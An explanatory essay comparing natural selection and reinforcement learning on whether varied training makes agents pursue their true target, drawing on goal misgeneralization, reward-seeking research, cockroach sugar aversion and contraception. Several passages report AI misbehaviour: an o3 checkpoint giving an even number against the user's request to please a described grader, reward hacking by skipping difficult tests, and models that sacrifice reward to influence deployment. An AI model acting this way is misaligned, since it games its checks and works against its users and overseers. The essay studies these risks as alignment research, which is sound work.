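# Does a varied environment turn proxy drives into pursuit of the true target? Evolution, reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

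## What does it mean for a proxy to give way to the true target?

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both shape behaviour by its results. Genes spread when the animals that carry them, and those animals' relatives, reproduce. Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, strengthens whatever a system did when it scored well. In both processes, motives matter only through the behaviour they produce, so an animal or an AI system can do well while pursuing something other than what the process selects for. Animals, for example, want food, sex and status, but as far as anyone can tell they don't want copies of their genes.

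One explanation is that ancestral environments were stable enough for those wants to suffice. If so, AI training is a worry, because developers train language models on many different tasks, and little stays constant across them except the scoring. A model trained that way might drop its narrower aims and pursue the score itself.

The target of a selection process is what it actually selects for. In reinforcement learning, the target is the score, called reward. In evolution, it is inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including its effect on relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. A proxy is something other than the target that correlated with it in the environments where selection happened.

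### Sugar and the coin

Sweet taste is a familiar proxy. Biologists have traditionally presumed that it evolved to steer animals towards calories, according to *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)*. Animals that liked ripe fruit ate more, survived lean seasons better and left more young, which inherited the liking. None of this requires the animals to have any idea of descendants. The liking also lasts only while it helps animals survive and reproduce. Cats, which live on meat, are indifferent to sugar and have a broken gene for part of the sweet receptor. *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire* (2024) reports that 63 of 117 carnivorous mammal species lack that part, after 17 separate losses.

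*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard artificial case, in which an agent was trained to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran right. Running right had scored as well as seeking the coin throughout training. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

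Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes. In each one, the model gets a task and acts on it, which for a language model means writing a response and perhaps running code. A grader then gives the result a score, called the reward. The grader may be a set of tests, a human rater, or a reward model, which is a second AI model trained to score outputs. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. In one common method, the algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and updates the model based on their relative rewards (Mao, Yu and colleagues, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a well-known reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Language models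 usually get a single reward at the end of an episode (Redwood Research, *Fitness-Seekers*, 2026), so useful and idle steps both get credit for it.

A language model usually never observes its reward. The training algorithm receives the reward after the episode ends, and only the resulting small changes to the model's parameters carry forward. (*Reward Is Enough* (2025) examines exceptions, in which the reinforcement learning happens inside the text the model is reading and its parameters don't change.) A model that aims at reward therefore has to infer what the grader checks, using the task and what it has learned about how such models are trained.

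None of this shows that training on reward produces a model that aims at reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies it. If an agent scores only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects, and just as strongly. Turner adds that evolution selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce animals that optimize it, so being selected for X does not in general imply pursuing X. That seems right, but it leaves open how often systems selected for X do pursue it. In an extreme case described in the essay *Physics of RL* (2026), a model could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and earn high reward without representing reward at all.

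*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and adjusts what it does to fit its beliefs about what earns reward from that grader. This is more specific than earning reward. In reinforcement learning, a proxy gives way to the target when this reasoning replaces aims like running right.

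### The target is not the intended goal

In the coin game, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, which makes it easy to confuse the intended goal with the reward. The intended goal is what the developers wanted the model to pursue, and reward usually measures it imperfectly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of a coding model whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, a model that aims only to write correct software will fail those tests. It will score below a model that passes them anyway and also writes code the reward model scores highly.

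From the standpoint of selection, the intended goal is another proxy, because it usually coincides with reward but diverges wherever the grader errs. Training that gradually removes proxies will remove this one too, unless the grader is right in the cases that matter. The machine-learning literature tends to use the terms differently. Langosco and colleagues, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, contrast a proxy with the designers' own goal, and the later paper explicitly assumes a reliable reward signal that favours that goal. Removing the proxy is desirable under that assumption, but without it the same training could produce a model that no longer pursues any proxy, including the goal its developers intended.

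In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a random odd number. The model was a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The prompt also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even outputs. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. It pursued the target, or its best guess at the target, instead of doing what the user asked.

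Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means scoring well by means the developers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can hack out of habit, such as by always adding a line that skips difficult tests, without considering a grader. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward. More varied training may not remove reward-seeking for the same reason. An ordinary proxy can earn low reward in some new environment, which gives training something to correct, but a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly earns high reward there too.

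Mallen and Shlegeris use "fitness-seeker" for any model that pursues reward or another close cause of its dispositions being selected. One of Redwood Research's examples is a model that wants to influence what happens in deployment and will give up reward to do so. In most of training, such a model would act just like a reward-seeker, so the claim that diversity favours "the target" is a claim about fitness-seekers in general.

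### Which variation counts

For this question, environments count as diverse only if they differ in which behaviour succeeds. If a fruit-eating ape moves from forest to savanna and its predators, climate and neighbours all change, sweetness still indicates calories, so these changes don't select against a sweet tooth.

A proxy drive can also give way when the surroundings barely change. German cockroaches live in kitchens, which looked much the same after insecticide baits made with corn syrup became popular in the early 1980s. But glucose now often came with poison. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes a population collected in Florida in 1989 that already refused glucose. The new consequence of eating sugar had changed the cockroaches' preference, which new surroundings alone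 would not have done.

The coin game fits this pattern. A program generated its levels afresh, with different layouts and obstacles, so by the ordinary meaning of the word the training was diverse. But the coin never moved. Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the idea an exact form. They consider policies, rules that fix what an agent does in each situation, and call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

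$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{proxy}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{true}}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ a policy, and $V$ the return that the policy can expect under each goal. Training on a million such levels gives no signal against pursuing the proxy well. Only distinguishing situations do, those in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the target call for different actions.

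Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward function across all their training tasks. A kludge, a set of narrow motivations that together score as well as one general goal would, might then need only one motivation for each kind.

### A break-even example

How common do distinguishing situations have to be? A deliberately simple calculation helps. Suppose a proxy-driven agent does as well as possible in most environments but loses an amount $L$ in a share $q$ of them. A target-driven agent never suffers that loss. It pays a constant extra cost $k$ everywhere instead, because working out what serves the target takes time, computation or energy and sometimes goes wrong. The proxy-driven agent loses $qL$ on average and the target-driven agent loses $k$, so selection favours the target-driven agent only when

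$$qL > k$$

Let $L = 10$ and $k = 0.5$. If the proxy fails in 2% of environments, the proxy-driven agent loses 0.2 on average and stays ahead by 0.3. If it fails in 10%, the proxy-driven agent loses 1.0 on average, and the target-driven agent wins by 0.5. The two break even at 5%. The total number of environments doesn't affect the result. One distinguishing environment among 50 and a hundred among 5,000 both give $q = 0.02$, so the proxy survives in both cases.

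Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a closely related result. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best policy's. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the paper models it as stopping within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it. When $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could therefore end with a proxy-pursuing policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. Here $\varepsilon$ is slack in the training, whereas $k$ is an ongoing penalty, but in both results the proxy can survive if distinguishing cases are rare enough.

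Experiments on cockroaches provide figures for a similar case. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, started 48 caged populations with equal numbers of glucose-averse and ordinary adults, gave them no poison, and fed them one of four diets. After 12 months, ordinary cockroaches were more common than equal fitness would predict on every diet, including those with almost no glucose, so the aversion lowers fitness even when there is little glucose to refuse. But in the laboratory's stock colony of averse cockroaches, two days of poisoned glucose bait a month were enough to keep the aversion near 100%. A deadly danger present about 7% of the time can evidently be enough, at least to keep rare sugar-eaters from spreading in a colony that is already averse. Jensen and colleagues propose experiments to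 find the lowest baiting frequency that would still favour aversion, which is the break-even value of $q$.

### Pressure, information and supply

The inequality captures one condition for a target to replace a proxy, which we can call pressure. The proxy's failures must be frequent and harmful enough to outweigh the disadvantages of pursuing the target. Replacement also requires two other conditions, which we assumed without stating them in the calculation.

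One is the agent's ability to tell what serves the target, which let the target-driven agent avoid the loss $L$. Suppose it can tell in only a fraction $p$ of the distinguishing environments and does no better than the proxy-driven agent in the others. Its advantage shrinks to $pqL$. With $q = 0.1$, $L = 10$ and $p = 0.4$, it gains 0.4, which no longer offsets a disadvantage of 0.5, so the proxy-driven agent does better again. For a language model that never observes its reward, $p$ depends on how predictable the grader is.

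The other is supply, because a target-directed disposition has to exist before anything can select it. Mao and colleagues show how much the starting point can matter, though for arithmetic and not for motives. They took two checkpoints of OLMo, an openly released language model, that both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems, and gave them the same training with reward for correct answers. One reached 8.5% in its best run, while the other reached 55% because it already contained far more for training to amplify.

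Supply also determines what the proxy competes with. The calculation compared two agents, but in practice there may also be a patched proxy, which needs fewer resources than general pursuit of the target and is good enough for the failures that actually occur. The cockroaches evolved such a patch. According to Wada-Katsumata and colleagues, a change in a single major gene makes glucose stimulate the nerve cells that respond to bitter substances, so sugar tastes bitter as well as sweet. A cockroach trying to maximize its descendants would refuse the bait but eat harmless glucose. The averse cockroaches refuse both, which puts them at a disadvantage in kitchens without bait.

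## Did evolution settle for proxies because the ancestral environment was stable?

Insecticide bait turned sugar from food into poison for kitchen cockroaches within a few years. For most of prehistory, the effects of the things people wanted don't seem to have changed so abruptly. People who ate well were more likely to survive, and sex regularly led to children. Status probably helped too. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, which found that wealthier men were more likely to obtain wives. People who pursued food, sex and status therefore tended to leave descendants, whether or not they wanted children.

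This is the core of the stability explanation, which in its strongest form needs only the links between the drives and reproduction to have held throughout. The surroundings themselves could vary, and they did. Symons notes that almost every feature of a species' ancestral environment varied, though within some range. If the links held, a drive for descendants as such would have led to nearly the same actions as the drives people already had. In the break-even calculation, $q$ would have been close to zero, so even a small added disadvantage $k$ would have kept the more general drive from spreading.

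The explanation also fits what biologists think about how complex adaptations arise. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that only conditions that recur over very many generations can produce them, because the selection pressure from a condition ends when the condition does. The fine tuning of human appetite therefore suggests that food had much the same value for a long time.

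Even in the ancestral environment, some proxies failed in every generation. Sex with a sibling satisfies the desire for sex but has large costs for fitness, so every family with a son and a daughter was a situation that distinguished the proxy from fitness. Selection favoured a specific distaste for sex with close relatives rather than a general concern for descendants. This was a patch, like the change that made glucose taste bitter to the cockroaches, and it was enough because the failure kept taking the same form. The stability explanation is therefore more plausible as a claim that the proxies failed in a few recurring ways than as a claim that they hardly ever failed.

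### Fitness is hard to observe

According to the information explanation, the obstacle is instead that an individual has very little way of telling which actions will lead to more descendants, even if a drive for descendants would have been advantageous in principle.

Cosmides and Tooby point out that trial-and-error learning needs some way to recognize an error, and no single sign of error works in every part of life. Suppose an ancestor learned that sex leads to children and so had sex at every opportunity. This would have included incest, which reduces fitness. Suppose the same person then learned to avoid sex with relatives, but overgeneralized and avoided relatives altogether. That would have reduced fitness too, because helping relatives often increases it. Many of the consequences also take generations to appear, so nobody can learn from them in time. A mind with no built-in knowledge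 also has too many possible actions to consider before it has to act.

Helping relatives is a good example of how little an individual can see. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help relatives can spread when

$$C < rB$$

where $C$ is the reproductive cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the relative and $r$ is how closely the two are related, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman one surviving child and give him 1.5 extra ones. Half of 1.5 is 0.75, which is less than 1, so her genes do better if she refuses. Her brother's genes do better if she helps, and so do their mother's, because the mother is equally related to both of them. Cosmides and Tooby point out that both relatives will therefore encourage her to help more than she should. Nothing she can observe would tell her that they are wrong. Selection does not face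 this problem, because it depends on the actual results of millions of lives over thousands of generations. It can favour roughly the right amount of helping even though no individual could have worked it out.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a phrase later writers often repeat. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the idea with taste. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

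These arguments are strongest against the view that the mind contains only general learning rules, which Cosmides and Tooby set out to refute. They are weaker against the possibility of a mind that has plenty of specialized knowledge and uses all of it for one purpose. Symons compares a human rule to maximize offspring to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", which could not choose a move. But a program that also has information about how the pieces move and which positions are strong can use winning as its criterion. The arguments therefore leave open why selection didn't produce minds that want descendants and are born knowing how to get them.

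### How desires make up for poor beliefs

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) answers this question with a model of an agent that meets a single option, such as a chance to eat, and accepts or rejects it. The agent survives long enough to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects, and both probabilities vary from one situation to the next. The agent doesn't observe them directly. It receives a signal about each, $s_p$ and $s_q$, and uses the same rule, $\phi$, to convert each signal into an estimate.

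The agent gets a utility of 1 from success. It may also get a utility $y$ from the act of accepting, such as the pleasure of eating. It accepts when

$$y + \phi(s_p) > \phi(s_q)$$

If $y$ is zero, the agent eats only because it believes eating will help it reproduce. If $y$ is positive, it also wants food for its own sake, which makes food a proxy.

To find the value of $y$ that selection favours, let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of accepting, and let $\delta = \phi(s_p) - \phi(s_q)$ be the agent's estimate of that advantage. The agent is undecided when $\delta = -y$. If accepting would on average have helped in these borderline cases, agents with a slightly larger $y$ will do better. If accepting would have hurt, agents with a slightly smaller $y$ will. Assuming that higher estimates never go with lower true advantages on average, the best $y$ satisfies

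$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

So $y = 0$ is best only if options that look equally good to the agent are equally good on average. An agent that understands its world perfectly meets this condition and does better by caring only about reproduction than by also caring about food. An agent that misreads its signals will almost always do better with some extra liking or disliking.

In one of the paper's examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The value of $q$ is always one third, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula gives $y = 1/3$. Working through the probabilities shows that an agent that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time, no better than accepting every option without looking. With $y = 1/3$, the success rate rises to about 52.5%. An agent that knew $q$ was one third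 would reach 55.6%.

Knowledge would therefore be better than a proxy if selection could supply it, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it usually can't. Selection can easily make people like carrots a little more, however complicated the link between eating carrots and having healthy children. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error. The model represents this difficulty by making the agent use one rule $\phi$ for all its signals. Real minds are less crude than this, as Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge, but the result doesn't hold without some such limit.

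Stability also matters in the model. If $p$ and $q$ never changed, the problem would be trivial, because selection could simply make the better action pleasant. Once they vary, the outcome depends on whether the agent can track the variation. In another example, the agent observes the option's value exactly, and the average value stays the same while the range changes. The best $y$ is 3/8 when the value ranges from 3/8 to 3/4, but falls to 1/8 when it ranges from 1/8 to 1. The optimal proxy is weaker because wider variation makes the agent's judgement more useful. But in a further example, where the value ranges from 0 to 1 and the agent's signal about it is useless, the best $y$ is so large that the agent always accepts. According to the paper, better information doesn't always weaken the proxy, because the result depends on borderline decisions, not average ones.

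Samuelson and Swinkels apply the same reasoning to ancestral life. Migration routes and good hunting methods changed quickly, but hunters could notice the changes. The risk of famine changed much less, and people could infer little about the next year from several years of plenty. It would have made sense for people to decide from their own beliefs whether a hunt was worth the danger, and to want any meat that was already in front of them. Samuelson and Swinkels explain fear of snakes similarly. If one crossing of an infested swamp in a thousand ends in a fatal bite and the rest are uneventful, a person will learn from experience that the swamp is safe, until a bite kills them. A poisonous mushroom that kills two people in a thousand and sickens the rest is deadlier per encounter, but most people who eat it discover their mistake and live, so an inborn fear of snakes is more valuable than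 an inborn fear of the mushroom.

The model doesn't explain why people don't also want descendants. Its agents always do, because they all value success, and the only question is whether they should value anything else too. A possible explanation is that as the agent's estimates become less informative, the best $y$ can grow without limit, until the agent's concern for success hardly ever changes what it does. Even a slight disadvantage to having that concern would then be enough to eliminate it. The model includes no such disadvantage, though, and another possibility is that the concern never existed.

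### Could genes have specified the goal?

According to the supply explanation, selection had no existing drive for inclusive fitness to act on. Mutations can readily strengthen or weaken an existing liking, but producing a concept of inclusive fitness and connecting it to motivation is a much larger step. Symons similarly observes that selection could not have given men a preference for women's age itself, only for visible features that reliably went with age. Inclusive fitness is much harder to see than age, and nobody had defined it before Hamilton.

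Most animals couldn't represent inclusive fitness. A commenter discussing Kaj Sotala's 2023 post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that a dragonfly's brain is too small, and that a dragonfly can't spare the space and energy for a bigger one. The commenter also suggests that for most of human evolution, even a human who deliberately maximized inclusive fitness would have done worse than other people, because the chance of reasoning badly was too high and it was safer to have some of the right answers built in.

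Rough versions of the goal are easier to come by. People had the idea of children and grandchildren long before 1964, and many people want children for their own sake. The supply explanation is therefore convincing for the exact target but less so for a simple wish for as many descendants as possible. It also has to be about the supply of motives, not only of concepts, because understanding what would spread one's genes evidently doesn't make one want to do it. People today understand heredity well, yet Symons observes that most of them "consciously choose to have many fewer children" than they know they could. Sperm banks offer men an easy way to have many more, but few men seek them out.

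The information and supply explanations differ on what would have happened if ancestral people had suddenly been able to see the full reproductive consequences of everything they did. The information explanation implies that a drive for descendants would then have become worth having, while the supply explanation implies that nothing would have happened until mutations produced one.

### Was there one target at all?

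All three explanations assume that evolution had a target that animals failed to adopt. Sotala rejects this assumption. When soot darkened the trees around English cities, birds ate the pale moths, and dark ones became common. Sotala thinks it more accurate to say that selection favoured dark colour than that it favoured fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and selection can later favour a different trait or even the opposite one. Some bacteria, for example, do better at some times by making a toxin and its antidote, and at other times by making neither. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, defends a related view. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, and concludes that the basic theory doesn't need to mention fitness.

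If Sotala is right, evolution never consistently selected humans for a single thing, so it's unsurprising that they don't pursue fitness. They pursue what it did select for, including sex, children and the company of others. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go and whose training consistently rewarded winning.

One reply is that the favoured traits were not arbitrary. Moths became darker when dark moths survived and reproduced better, and paler when pale ones did. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, while neither colour explains both. The contrast is with a breeder who picks a colour by drawing lots and then arranges for moths of that colour to breed. It would be odd to say that fitness was the goal there, because the colour was chosen first and the fitness followed from it.

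Another reply uses conditional traits. When an animal population moves from a cold region to a warm one, selection favours first long fur and then short fur, but it favours the rule "if cold, grow long fur, otherwise short" throughout. Some animals do follow rules like that. In principle, a rule that covered every circumstance would be a complete strategy for maximizing inclusive fitness, and selection would always favour it if it had no drawbacks. Real organisms carry only fragments because complexity has drawbacks and because rules that go unused for long enough decay.

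This second reply seems to me to answer the main objection, since whether "fitness" names a target or a measure is partly a matter of wording. An accurate disposition to do whatever leaves the most descendants, if it took few resources, would have done well in all the environments that favoured different traits, and that is what matters here. Sotala's argument is more useful as a warning about how indirect the selection was. Caring about fitness as such could have benefited an ancestor only through the particular things it led them to do.

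Sotala later distinguished two claims that the original post had treated as one. Sotala accepts the weaker claim, that a drive keeps operating when circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it. The stronger claim, which Sotala rejects, is that human behaviour is now almost unrecognizable from the standpoint of what evolution selected for, and that we should expect trained AI systems to go equally far astray. Contraception is the main evidence on both sides.

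### Contraception as a natural experiment

Reliable contraception lets people have sex without having children. It is the closest historical parallel to poisoned sugar, and at first sight it shows a proxy drive persisting when it no longer serves its target.

The link between sex and raising children was never complete, however. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. A child needs years of care to survive, so the desire for sex was never enough by itself to leave descendants. People also needed to want to keep and look after children, and most still do. In a 2022 survey Sotala cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Still, infanticide comes after a long, dangerous pregnancy, so modern contraception made it far easier to have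 sex without raising a child.

That should have changed what selection acts on. Where people can't control conception, how many children they have depends on things like their health, marriages and luck, but where they can, it depends much more on whether they want children. If some of the variation in that desire is genetic, selection on it should now be stronger.

Twin studies can estimate how much of the variation in fertility is genetic. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, so a trait in which identical twins are more alike probably has a genetic component. In *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999) studied Danish twins born in 1870–1910 and 1953–64, on either side of much of the decline in family size. Genetic differences accounted for about 30–50% of the variation in fertility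 among women born in 1880–90 and those born after 1955. The share was substantially smaller for women born before 1880 or between those two groups, and it was generally smaller for men.

Kohler and colleagues found the strongest genetic effects where people deliberately controlled their fertility and had relatively equal social and economic opportunities. They concluded that the genes mainly affect the motivation to have children, and data on when people first tried to have a child supported this. In *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001) studied Danish twins born in 1953–59 and found a moderate genetic influence on the number of children and a stronger one on the age at which people first tried for a pregnancy. The influence on age is harder to explain by differences in the ability to conceive, because trying is a decision. *Is the Family Size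 of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that researchers haven't identified any inheritance of the ability to conceive in populations without contraception.

We can't safely infer that the desire for children became more important simply because contraception spread. The genetic share of variation in family size, called heritability, fell again after the women born in 1880–90, although people still knew how to limit their families. *The Biodemography of Fertility* explains that heritability can also change while the genes and their effects stay the same. Suppose genetic differences contribute 1 unit of variance in family size and everything else contributes 4. Heritability is then 20%. If social change reduces the other variance to 1.5, heritability doubles to 40%, although the genetic variance hasn't changed.

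Genes that affect family size also need not work through a desire for children. Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, write that genes can affect the preference for nurturing, but also how attractive someone is to potential spouses, or their cognitive abilities, which change what they would give up by having a child early. The twin estimates combine all these effects.

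Even so, the estimates matter, because the number of children a person has is nearly a direct measure of fitness in countries where few children die. By a standard result in population genetics, selection raises the average each generation by the heritable variance divided by the average. Suppose people have two children on average, with a variance of 2, and 30% of this variance is heritable, meaning that parents pass it on. The heritable variance is then 0.6, and selection alone would raise the average by 0.3 children per generation, which is very fast by evolutionary standards. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites a much lower estimate of genetic influence, about 15%, from a study of the intervals between births. With that estimate, the increase would be 0.15 children per generation.

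Both figures are uncertain, because the calculation assumes that the same genes will have the same effects in the next generation, and the Danish cohorts suggest that they may not. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* also argues that widespread birth control has reduced the opportunity for selection, because family sizes now differ less. Selection on the desire for children could still be stronger than before, because a larger share of the remaining selection can act on that desire.

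Average family size has fallen. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* says that this fall and the move to later parenthood can't be mainly due to genetic or biological factors. A larger social trend towards smaller families could be masking a genetic trend towards wanting more children. To detect the genetic trend, researchers would need to compare people who have finished having children in successive generations, as *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* recommends. The twin studies show heritable variation that selection could act on, but they don't show that the desire for children has become more common.

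If contraception leads evolution to favour a stronger desire for children, that desire will still be a proxy for passing on genes, though a closer one than the desire for sex. People can satisfy it by adopting, which passes on none of their genes, while anonymous sperm donors pass on their genes without getting a child to raise. When contraception breaks the link between sex and reproduction, selection favours whatever available motive makes up for the lost births, and wanting children would make up for them almost completely.

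### Would more variation have changed the outcome?

The stability explanation implies that a varied ancestral environment would have led people to pursue descendants directly, if the variation had regularly broken the links between their drives and descendants in new ways. Eating well or having high status would sometimes have had to reduce the number of children people raised, and the causes would have had to differ so much that adjusting the drives one at a time was impractical. Contraception doesn't test this because it is a single lasting change, not a series of varied ones.

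On the information explanation, the answer depends on what people could have learned. Samuelson and Swinkels's examples suggest that variation favours relying more on judgement only if people can observe it; otherwise, proxies continue to guide behaviour. Variation alone would not have made the effect of helping a brother any easier to see. Greater variety could even have produced more proxies. For any given way of interpreting signals, their model has only one value of $q$ at which the agent needs no extra liking or disliking, so an agent that meets many kinds of situation may benefit from a separate liking or disliking for each.

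If the supply explanation is right, more variation would not have directly produced a drive to leave descendants. It would have increased the advantage of having such a drive without supplying the mutations the drive requires. Over a long period, variation might have favoured bigger brains and better reasoning, which could have made the drive easier to evolve, but variation wouldn't guarantee this.

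Human history doesn't separate these three explanations well, because for most of it the proxies stayed linked to reproduction, the consequences were invisible and the concept was missing. Modern people with contraception can have sex without reproducing, and they understand heredity well, but most still don't pursue descendants for their own sake. All three explanations allow for that, since inherited motives take many generations to change and reliable contraception has been widespread for only a few.

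## Does a changing environment push evolution towards more general goals?

Campers in California hang their food from high branches at night to keep it from bears, and the bears have learned to look for the ropes and climb the trees. A commenter on *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post about animal motivation, points out that this happened within living memory, which is arguably too fast for a genetic adaptation. The bears want the same thing as before and have only learned a new way to get it.

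A changing environment might favour learning of this sort. It might also favour more general drives, such as a desire for whatever raises an animal's status, over desires for particular foods or places. Or it might favour the pursuit of inclusive fitness itself. All three would make an animal more adaptable, but only the third would replace a proxy with the true target.

### When learning pays

An animal in a world that never changes has little to learn, because selection can build in the right response. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, give the example of zebras, which all have stripes. If conditions vary, selection may instead favour plasticity, the ability of the same genes to produce different traits in different conditions. Plasticity doesn't always involve learning what works. Some water fleas have an inborn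 tendency to grow armour when they detect signs of predators. Sticklebacks, however, try different ways of handling food and keep the ones that work best.

How often the environment changes also matters. Suppose that one of two kinds of berry is poisonous. If it is always the red one, an inborn dislike of red is best. If it is red in some generations and blue in others, but never switches within a lifetime, an animal that learns from one stomach ache does better than an animal born disliking either colour. If the poison switches unpredictably from day to day, an animal can't use yesterday's stomach ache to tell which berry is safe today, so learning is useless. The climate swings of human prehistory would therefore have favoured learning only where conditions lasted long enough for people to use what they had learned.

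Variation can also favour a compromise. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe a bird that can't be sure whether times are good or lean. If the signs are unreliable or take too long to gather, the bird may do best to ignore them and behave in a way that works fairly well in both conditions.

A stickleback that keeps whatever works best needs a standard for what works, such as how much food it gets. Learning replaces inborn instructions about how to get food, but not the inborn tendency to treat food as good. If anything, that tendency becomes more important, because more of the animal's behaviour depends on it.

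### Why novelty favours wants over fixed responses

The economist Arthur Robson has argued that novelty explains why animals have wants rather than just a long list of fixed responses. Robson and Robalino (2025) restate the argument in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Selection can't prepare a response to new local conditions, but the individual can observe them. Selection does reflect many generations' experience of long-run effects, such as the benefits of a balanced diet. It therefore works well for selection to supply the wants and for the individual to work out how to satisfy them.

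In their model, an individual divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. It produces offspring at the rate

$$\lambda(\pi_1 p_1,\ \pi_2 p_2,\ \dots)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of time it spends on food $i$, $p_i$ is its chance of finding that food in the place it has chosen, and $\lambda$ converts a diet into offspring. If the chances stay the same for long enough, selection can fix the whole routine, including the places. If they change too quickly for that, but the individual can observe them, selection can do just as well by making $\lambda$ the individual's utility function. The individual then wants the diet that yields the most offspring and finds its own way of getting it.

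This only works if $\lambda$ stays the same while the chances change. In the model, novelty favours flexible wants because it brings new means to the same ends. Poisoned bait in the cockroaches' kitchens changed $\lambda$, so wanting glucose became deadly however cleverly a cockroach looked for it.

Robson (2001), *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers choices between options whose odds the individual doesn't know, like a row of slot machines. A utility function based on expected offspring, combined with a simple rule of thumb, lets individuals adapt to any odds. Conversely, if a rule is optimal whatever the odds, an individual who follows it must choose as if they had exactly this utility function.

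An example shows why a wide range of odds matters. Suppose a fish adds 2.5 times as much to expected offspring as a basket of fruit, but a forager values it only twice as much. Fruit-picking succeeds 80% of the time. The forager should go fishing whenever the chance of a catch is above 32%, but goes only when it is above 40%. Where fishing always succeeds 60% of the time, the forager still goes fishing, so the mistake is harmless and selection can't correct it. If the forager's descendants face every possible chance of success, some will pick fruit when the chance of a catch is between 32% and 40% and they should be fishing, so selection will favour those who value fish more accurately.

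This seems to me the best theoretical case that variety brings drives closer to the target. But Robson's converse is only about choices, so an animal could meet the standard with well-balanced appetites and no idea of offspring. Also, only the odds of getting each outcome vary, while the value of each outcome for reproduction stays fixed. If fish became poisonous, the forager with the most accurate appetite for fish would suffer most.

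### Goals too complex for a drive

Status is harder to pursue than fish, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny uses it as an example of a goal that a simple drive can't capture. *Drives and Preferences* explains that the situations in which a primate gains status share no sensory pattern, so the animal has to track social relationships, which requires abstract representation. In Sterelny's terms, such an animal has a preference, meaning that it represents a state of the world and tries to bring it about. A drive such as thirst only signals a need and pushes the animal to act.

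Sterelny argues that misleading environments can favour animals that combine many signs into something like a belief, but does not conclude that complex environments favour preferences generally. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) traces the argument from the simplest cases. A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, which works as long as gusts reliably mean danger. But other animals can easily exploit such simple cues. Some predators lure fireflies by imitating their mating flashes. Reed warblers have to recognize cuckoo eggs that resemble their own, so they use the egg's size, colour, shape and timing, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

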